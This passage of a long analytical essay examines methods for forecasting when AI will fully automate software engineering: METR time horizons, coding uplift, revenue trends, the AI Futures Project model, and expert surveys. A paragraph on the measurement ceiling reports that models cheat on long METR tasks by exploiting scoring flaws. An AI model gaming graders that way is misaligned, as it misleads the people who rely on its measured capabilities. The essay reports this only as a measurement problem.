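Lifland read the critique before publication and accepted some of its points, though he disagreed about method. In a revised model, he gave the 10% a range of values and dropped a supporting argument about shorter delays before release. He also agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. His better defence was that he had never fully trusted the model. Its median for SC was December 2028, but he had moved his own to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and he later judged 2030 the better forecast. Supporters added that the makers built the model to record their beliefs so that others could examine them. That is reasonable, but it means that the model is not independent evidence for those beliefs.

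The group replaced the model in December 2025, but the assumption remained just as important. One commenter set the new model so that each doubling of the horizon was as hard as the last, and got a date of 2042 for AC, compared with Kokotajlo's median at the time of late 2029. The commenter's date is also much later than those in the table, because the new model ties the horizon to effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software) rather than to calendar time. If growth in effective compute slows, each doubling takes longer.

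Measurements since then don't clearly favour either side. The *AI 2027* graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August of that year, and the best model's was 3.1 hours the following May, so growth was slower than the graph showed. But it was faster than the original seven-month trend. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and Mythos Preview had one of at least 16 hours about 13 months later. Ignoring the change of task set, that is at least 3.1 doublings, or about one every four months. The measurements would look much the same if growth had switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one.

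Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth was therefore relatively easy to achieve, which is a reason not to read too much into the exact shape of the historical curve.

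The best argument for acceleration is that AI now helps to build AI. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. If the horizon's growth sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and AI would meet the one-year requirement around the start of 2028.

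That step needs caution. The index covers one company, and outsiders can check little of it because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much" and METR's own Ajeya Cotra, who wants far more concrete evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. An index that rises 1.9 times as fast at a steady rate also still grows exponentially, only more steeply. The curve becomes infinite only if the speed-up keeps growing.

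### The measurement ceiling of 2026

By the time this dispute could have been settled, METR was running out of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The larger set had few tasks of 16 hours or more, and when METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable. A curve can locate the 50% point well only if there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that point. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results.

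Cheating makes this problem worse, because the success rate then depends on how the grader scores it. Suppose a model solves five of ten long tasks without cheating, exploits a scoring flaw in three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% if the grader excludes those three runs. Such choices would matter less with hundreds of informative tasks. In June 2026 METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

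The ceiling affects the 80% horizon less because that horizon lies at shorter lengths, where METR has more tasks. This is a good reason to start the formula from 3.1 hours rather than "at least 16". A forecaster who starts from 16 hours, accepts 50% success on one-year tasks and assumes four months per doubling gets September 2028. Because 16 hours is a minimum, that is the latest date consistent with those assumptions.

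On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but their lengths are estimates, so errors in human times matter more than before. A forecaster who uses the new values should also take the doubling time from the new set, since a jump caused by changing the tasks can look like progress.

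### Clean tasks and messy work

Even a perfect measurement on METR's tasks would not show how far the result applies to ordinary engineering. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own everyday work and that none met the standard it expects of employees.

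Two AI companies have published success rates for agents on the companies' own research work. Naam estimates from these rates that the 80% horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's reference times explain only part of the gap, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed.

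Forecasters can reasonably reply that a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would add 20 months if horizons on real work double every four months, as fast as those on benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential trends similar to those for software tasks, though at different levels, in other fields such as self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. The requirement of a one-year horizon is also meant to cover some of this gap already, so adding the full 20 months would count part of it twice.

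The reply fails if the gap is widening, as Naam believes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two March figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures puts it at 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark trend. But the October curve is flatter, which means the agents improved much more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% horizon therefore rises only from 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate it would take about 19 months to double.

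The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Success also depends as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A change in the mix of tasks that researchers hand over could therefore flatten the curve even if the agents stayed the same.

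These figures still show how much the forecast depends on the choice of trend. There is less need for a large safety margin on real work, so this example assumes that a horizon of one month (167 hours) would be enough. Reaching it from 16 minutes in October 2026 would take 9.3 doublings, the same number as in the benchmark example. The horizon would reach one month in late 2029 if each doubling took four months, or in 2041 if each took 19 months.

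## Forecasting from the speed-up AI gives to engineers, and from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its preferred method from time horizons to coding uplift, the speed-up AI gives to engineers. It also added a method based on AI companies' revenue and kept time horizons as a third method.

### Why the group prefers uplift

The group's December 2025 model had a setting for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by a METR researcher, changing that setting alone could move the date for an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. The researcher suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the setting, and that rough estimates of uplift could give a much narrower range of dates.

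The AI Futures Project gives similar reasons for its change. Forecasters disagree less about what uplift would correspond to AC than about what horizon would. The group also expects uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than the horizon, so the forecast date depends less on guessing the shape of the curve.

Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. METR can calculate a horizon by running a model on a few hundred tasks, but to measure uplift, a researcher has to compare engineers' work with what the same engineers would have done without AI. METR found that developers in its productivity trials held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trials missed some of the work where AI might have helped most. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

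### The three-parameter model

The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI has no effect, so subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds. A rise from 1.1x to 1.2x increases total output by 9% but doubles AI's contribution. The formula is

time to AC = *D* × log2((*A* − 1)/(*P* − 1)),

where *P* is the present uplift, *A* is the uplift that corresponds to AC, and *D* is the doubling time of uplift minus 1.

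Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x at AC and a doubling time of five months. AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in about May 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows the same date for these inputs. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, so the forecast could first be tested within months if anyone could measure uplift well.

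The table keeps the 20x requirement and varies the other two inputs.

| Present uplift (August 2026) | Doublings to 20x | 3.5 months each | 5 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | March 2029 | April 2030 | October 2031 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2x | 4.2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | 2.7 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

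With a five-month doubling time, assuming an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x delays the forecast date of AC by a year, and assuming 4x brings it forward by eight months. Both 1.2x and 4x come from studies or surveys. The formula is most sensitive when uplift is close to 1x. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x would be hard to detect in a trial of a few dozen developers, yet it moves the date by almost a year.

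As the group claims, the required uplift matters less. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, and even raising it from 10x to 100x adds only 17 months.

### What an uplift of 20x means

In the earlier example of an AI that only matches the human engineers, the uplift at AC would be 2x, assuming AI and people can each do any part of the work equally well. The group expects AI to be much better at some coding tasks than at others, which would make the uplift at AC far higher.

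Suppose that coding consists of 20 tasks that take engineers equally long, and that AI does 19 of them almost instantly but cannot do the last. The engineers now spend all their time on the last task, and the company produces 20 times as much as before. Without the engineers, it would finish nothing. Now suppose that AI learns to do the last task, but needs as much time for it as the engineers used to need for all 20. AI alone now produces as much as the engineers alone would, which meets the definition of AC. AI and engineers together still produce about 20 times as much as either would alone.

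A company that dismissed its engineers at that moment would lose about 95% of its output, so full automation would come later than AC. How much later depends on how fast AI improves at the task it does worst.

Brooks's argument implies that AI can give engineers a 2x speed-up while people still do half of the work, but a 20x speed-up only if people do no more than 5% of it. The forecast therefore assumes that AI will take over most of the half that people still do, including the parts that have been hardest to automate.

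Brendan Halstead, the August forecast's third author, thinks "epistemics and alignment" might slow the growth in uplift. In other words, engineers may have to keep checking AI's work because it reasons badly or doesn't do what they intended. Uplift could then grow more slowly if AI improves less quickly in these respects than in technical skill. He also gives a counterargument, which is that such problems have already held uplift down, so the past trend should partly reflect them.

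The value of 20x is partly a judgement. The group's full model gives a median of 32x, and the forecasters lower this to 20x because the model does not account for using AI on tasks that people do more efficiently.

### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo's present uplift of 2x combines figures that measure different things:

- METR's trial found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.
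- An Anthropic staff survey published in April 2026 gave a geometric mean of 4x.
- The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour that goes into AI research. The uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher.

A fourth estimate uses output instead of opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this would imply for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. If each line is as useful and concise as before 2025, all the economic models he tried give an uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. That assumption is doubtful, since an agent may write 80 lines where a person would have written 30. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion,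 and that only Claude checked his mathematics.

Self-reports may overstate uplift for several reasons. Anthropic's employees develop and sell the tool they are rating. They also have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it, which gets harder as they forget what working without it was like. An engineer may build four dashboards instead of one because AI makes them quick to build, and truthfully report four times the output, although the company would never have paid for the extra three. The group itself thinks the employees probably overestimate uplift.

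A forecaster's own estimate of the speed-up can also be too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest a larger effect. Kokotajlo had lengthened his doubling time partly because Greenblatt and Lifland thought the speed-up was growing more slowly than the surveys suggested.

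### Does a constant bias cancel out?

The doubling time comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys. Staff reported an uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each.

The group lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. It replaces the model's actual release date with the later date when the trend would have reached the same capability, which extends the interval from seven months to about 12.5.

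The forecasters accept that staff may exaggerate the speed-up, but argue that this hardly affects the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased. One can test this argument by correcting the two survey results in different ways.

| Assumed error | Uplift with Sonnet 4.5 | Uplift with Mythos Preview | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25x | 4x | 3.6 | 3.5 months |
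| Staff overstate AI's contribution threefold both times | 1.08x | 2x | 3.6 | 3.5 months |
| Staff overstate total uplift by 20% both times | 1.04x | 3.3x | 5.8 | 2.2 months |
| Staff are right at first, then overstate AI's contribution threefold | 1.25x | 2x | 2.0 | 6.3 months |

The reply holds exactly if staff always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor. If they overstate total uplift by a constant percentage, true growth is faster than reported. But if the exaggeration grows, as in the last row, the doubling time rises to 6.3 months. With uplift at 2x in August 2026, AC would then arrive in November 2028, a year later than with a doubling time of 3.5 months.

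A constant bias still changes the date, because the formula also uses the present uplift. If a reported 4x uplift is really 2x, AC comes eight months later at five months per doubling, even if the growth rate is accurate.

The surveys are also hard to compare because, according to a footnote to the August post, the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, which would make the first figure too high and the measured growth too slow. A few very large answers can raise a geometric mean above a median, which would make growth look too fast. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger, and two points are too few to show whether one of them is wrong.

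Later self-reports roughly continue the trend. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. AI's contribution (the multiple minus one) therefore slightly more than doubled, from about 5 to 11.

These answers came from informal polls and interviews and covered all kinds of work. If coding uplift had really been 12x in October 2026, the simple model would put AC in about February 2027. Kokotajlo's August inputs imply an uplift of only 2.3x for October 2026.

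The staff's figure of 12 is far above the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index. Both figures could be right, because research also needs computing power, which engineers cannot increase by working faster. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. But the gap is large enough that the staff could still be exaggerating a lot, and a single average growth rate cannot show whether the exaggeration has increased.

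### Forecasting from revenue

The revenue method replaces staff opinions with money that customers pay. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project found that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer had grown tenfold for every 15 points on this index. As a formula,

*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15),

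where *R*₀ and *E*₀ are today's revenue and ECI score, and *R* is the revenue at a future score *E*. The forecaster then guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an AC, and calculates when the index will reach the corresponding score.

In August the group put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, so the formula implies a tenfold rise in revenue every year. Anthropic's revenue has grown that fast for several years. The forecasters expect growth to slow soon and use median rates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

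Suppose that the leading company will build an AC when its revenue reaches 20 times its August 2026 level. That would happen in December 2027 if revenue grows tenfold a year, or in April 2028 if it grows sixfold. If the multiple is 100 instead of 20, the dates become August 2028 and March 2029. Both multiples are invented for this example. Forecasters also have to guess the multiple, because no company has yet built an AC.

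Tying revenue to the index instead of the calendar lets the forecast adjust when expected growth in capability changes, for example because data centre construction slows or AI starts to speed up research.

A company can earn more without improving its AI, by moving chips from research to serving customers or by widening its profit margin on each request. As AC approaches, it could instead earn less by keeping its chips for its own research. The formula includes neither effect. The group warns that even without them, revenue might not keep growing exponentially with the index.

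Customers also pay only for what a company has released. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are internal and unreleased. The company could therefore be using an AC before it affects revenue. But revenue can also rise because lawyers and students buy subscriptions, which is little evidence of whether the company still needs its engineers.

The *AI 2027* scenario has looked on schedule when measured by revenue but far behind when measured by uplift. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that by the group's own grading, uplift had reached only 17% of the level in the scenario, while revenue had reached 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

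The uplift in that comparison is for AI research in general, not just coding. Part of the shortfall came from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. More than a year later, it was still revising its estimate of the uplift in early 2025, which is a reason to doubt any precise figure for the present.

### How the full AI Futures Model works

The simple formulas leave out AI's effect on its own development. The full AI Futures Model includes it by tracking effective compute (training compute adjusted for better software). Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the ECI. The model then works in a loop:

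1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
2. The model combines the work of AI agents and human engineers into a total amount of coding labour, which gives the coding uplift.
3. More coding labour speeds up research, which improves the software used in training.
4. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop begins again.

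The group sets the S-curve's ceiling above 100%, so that AI eventually does every coding task. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always keep some important tasks. The higher ceiling assumes that coding will be fully automated at some point, so the model can only help estimate when. It also makes the doubling time of uplift minus 1 shrink as AC approaches, whereas the three-parameter model keeps it constant.

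The forecast date depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. With its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project predicted full coding automation three to five years later than with its previous model, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

In August the group corrected two simplifications. The first was treating the current pace of research as if AI contributed nothing to it, which would have made the forecasts too early now that AI does contribute. The second was letting software improvements take effect without a new training run. Including these runs slows progress somewhat after AC.

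Each of the three forecasting methods sets the effective compute at which AC arrives. With horizons or revenue, the forecaster extends the trend to the chosen requirement and reads off the effective compute at that point. With uplift, the forecaster enters the present uplift, its doubling time, and an assumption about how much coding tasks differ in difficulty, and the model calculates when AI can do all of them. If a few tasks are much harder than the rest, AI may do most coding long before it can do all of it without people.

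Each forecaster assigns a weight to each of the three methods, and the model mixes their distributions using those weights. Suppose uplift has a weight of 50% and the other two methods have 25% each. If the three methods give AC a 60%, 50% and 30% chance by a certain date, the combined chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 50%, so that date is the median of the mixture.

Finally, the forecasters adjust the result for whatever they think the model leaves out. The August forecasts below assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

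| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved the model's output only one month earlier, because events seemed to be following *AI 2027* at about 75% of its speed, a pace that would put AC in mid-2027. His April median, based on horizons, had been mid-2028, so the August update as a whole moved his median about half a year earlier.

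Halstead thought the model's probabilities for AC were too high. To allow for unknown problems, he reduced the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland made a similar allowance, but a smaller one than he had made for the group's earlier model. He also thinks a shortage of good training data could delay AC, which the model doesn't represent separately. The group revised all these forecasts in November.

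### Three methods, one set of forecasters

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and horizons gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. It would be a good reason if the three methods were likely to be wrong in different ways.

In each method, the forecaster has to guess at least one number: the horizon, uplift or revenue that corresponds to AC. Someone who already expects AC around 2028 may find values that lead to that date more plausible, even without calculating the forecast. The group acknowledges in a footnote that this may have subconsciously biased its choices, though the forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

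The three methods also share most of their components: the projections of computing power, the link between effective compute and capability, and the feedback from AI to research. An error in any of these would tend to move all three dates in the same direction.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* estimates have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, they are worth

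*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. With three methods and no correlation, the answer is 3. With a correlation of 0.7, it is 1.25, so the second and third methods together add only a quarter as much information as one independent estimate would. Nobody knows the true correlation, but with shared inputs and shared authors it is unlikely to be small.

Despite the agreement, METR's findings at Anthropic came as a large surprise within three months of the August forecast. They implied that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

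The METR note that criticised the horizon method is a slightly more independent comparison, because someone outside the group wrote it. Its simplified version of the model put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. But the note dates from February 2026, before much of the evidence used in August, and it forecasts a broader milestone than AC, so its later date is only weak evidence against the group's forecast.

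A better test would have different people choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's dates. Who chooses the inputs can make a large difference. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and discussed the same evidence, yet their August medians for AC were 26 months apart.

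## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites

Surveys, panels and forecasting sites combine the opinions of hundreds or thousands of people into one date or probability. Most of these people use no explicit model, unlike the few people behind the AI Futures Project's dates, who share one. None of the four sources described here includes a question about when AI will do all the work of software engineers, so a reader has to start from the closest question available.

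### Who answers, and how organisers combine the answers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the latest round, the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals answered questions nearly identical to the earlier ones. For events such as full automation, some participants name the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, while others give probabilities for fixed years. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

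The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, of whom about 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. About 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. On most questions, each person gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, and the institute reports the median of the middle estimates. This median does not show how much the forecasts vary. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

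Metaculus lets anyone who registers enter a forecast and change it at any time. Its headline figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

The AI 2025 survey was run once and covered only 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers reached them through Twitter, a mailing list and personal contacts. Most were newcomers to AI; according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% claimed some experience in the field, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

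| Instrument | Who answers | Nearest question | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers | AI builds a payment processing site from scratch | at least a 50% chance by 2028 |
| LEAP | 339 experts | AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2030 |
| Metaculus | about 1,900 registered users | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI 2025 | 421 readers and contacts of AI Digest | best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 88% |

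The AI Impacts answer dates from October 2023, before coding agents were in common use. The LEAP answer is from spring 2026 and the Metaculus one from July 2026. Metaculus's conditions for a general AI system include solving at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems and passing a robotics test. Its forecast date may therefore depend on progress in robotics and be weak evidence of when software engineering will be automated.

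How organisers combine answers can affect the result as much as the answers themselves. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2035 at 10%, 20% and 90%. Their average is 40% and their median is 20%. AI Impacts averages the answers, while LEAP mostly reports medians, so their figures would differ even if the same people answered both surveys.

### Every task or every occupation

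AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Separate questions ask when all occupations will be fully automatable and when AI will reach narrower milestones, including two on coding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) lists those two among the milestones that researchers expected soonest.

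| What machines can do (2023 survey) | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment processing site; download and fine-tune a language model | not published as a headline figure | 2028 or earlier |
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the two 50% dates should be about the same. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that the occupation question also requires economic deployment, but that question asks what will be automatable, which is about what machines can do. Differences between respondents are also unlikely to explain the gap, because participants received random selections of the questions.

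The word "occupation" may make people imagine a real surgeon or teacher losing a job, so they allow for laws, customs and customers despite the instruction not to. "Task" may suggest a well-defined exercise. Whatever the cause, respondents might give a much earlier date if asked when AI could do every task of a software engineer than if asked when the occupation could be automated. Researchers could measure the effect for software by putting one question to a random half of the sample and the other to the rest.

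Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can also move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for automating every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. To see how researchers' views have changed, a forecaster should compare answers to identical questions, because comparing an old answer about occupations with a new one about tasks would greatly exaggerate the change.

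Half of the AI 2025 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the AI Impacts date. Epoch AI gives the definition as "every task", but AI Digest's question said "every cognitive task", which leaves out physical work, so the wording explains some of the difference. Some probably also comes from the year or more between the surveys, and some from the AI 2025 respondents, who had chosen to follow a publication about rapid AI progress.

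The evidence is mixed on how much forecasts depend on which experts are asked. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. But *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. It draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists in AI forecasting put the chance of sharply faster progress at 20%, while superforecasters put it at 8%. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure a difference between academics and company researchers, but LEAP could also miss one, because its "industry" group is broad and most people in the AI industry do not work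 at a leading developer.

Forecasting sites publish their exact questions, which makes unusual conditions easier to spot. For example, the full title of Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* limits the question to "a Claude Opus 4 scale model by Anthropic". The question would stay open if a much larger model, or one from another company, reached eight hours first. The answer therefore depends on how capable a model of a given size can become, and may be later than the date when any AI reaches eight hours.

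### What LEAP asks about software engineers

LEAP comes closest to describing automated software engineering in a question about AI in general. The question describes three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030, each with a sentence on freelance software engineering. To count, AI must do the work as reliably as professionals did in 2025 and for no more than their salary.

| Scenario | Freelance software engineering at the end of 2030 | Average expert answer |
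|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | 28% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | 49% |
| Rapid | "No human freelance software engineer can outperform AI" | 23% |

The 49% is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures. Even the rapid scenario falls short of full automation, because freelance jobs usually start after a client has decided what to order. The 23% is not the experts' probability for that sentence.

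One fault in the question is that each scenario covers much more than software. In the rapid scenario, AI can also make an album worthy of a Grammy, and robots can fix plumbing and do the dishes. An expert who was certain that AI would outperform every freelance engineer, but doubted the robots, might reasonably have chosen the moderate scenario. The slow scenario has the same problem, since it includes household robots able to load a dishwasher. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the question's faults, argued that such robots would already be considerable progress. The slow scenario's description of coding, by contrast, may be nearly out of date. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours suggests that it can do about half or more of eight-hour freelance jobs, if those jobs are as well specified as METR's tasks.

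The other reason is that the survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the first version of the institute's report presented the answer as the chance of rapid progress. In titotal's illustrative example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. That expert should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

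Under the same assumptions, if all the experts had answered the question as written, an average of 23% would correspond to a belief of only (23 − 20)/(90 − 20), or about 4%. Nobody knows how many did, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute corrected its report but defended the question, because it can score the answers against the panel's later vote. titotal suggested asking experts for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote.

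In April and May 2026 LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

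People often quote 2050 without the condition. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This puts the overall median at about 2057, which is only approximate because the calculation combines medians from separate answers.

The AGI definition is both too strict and too lenient for forecasting the full automation of software engineering. It is too strict because the AGI date depends on the last occupation to be automated, and software engineering could be fully automated decades before law or management. It is too lenient because it allows people to keep a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If that tenth included deciding what a system should do, companies would still need engineers after AGI had arrived.

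### How the coding forecasts turned out

Benchmark questions are less interesting than questions about AGI, but they have answers within a year or two.

| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | at least 33% |
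| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real Python projects. The AI 2025 respondents expected the best model to solve 88% of them, and it solved 81%. Some expected a high score because AI companies were training their models to do well on this benchmark, others because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI accepts these arguments and is not sure why the score stayed lower. 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested, so a single model would have had to solve more problems than all of them combined to reach 88%.

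Forecasters with good overall records also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th out of 413, but this benchmark was his worst question compared with other forecasters, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that *AI 2027*'s forecast for this benchmark was also too high.

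The same respondents forecast scores that were too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Several thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous, so they were partly forecasting what companies would report rather than what AI could do. On RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering, the median forecast was almost exactly right. But the result it was compared with came from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models had not been tested.

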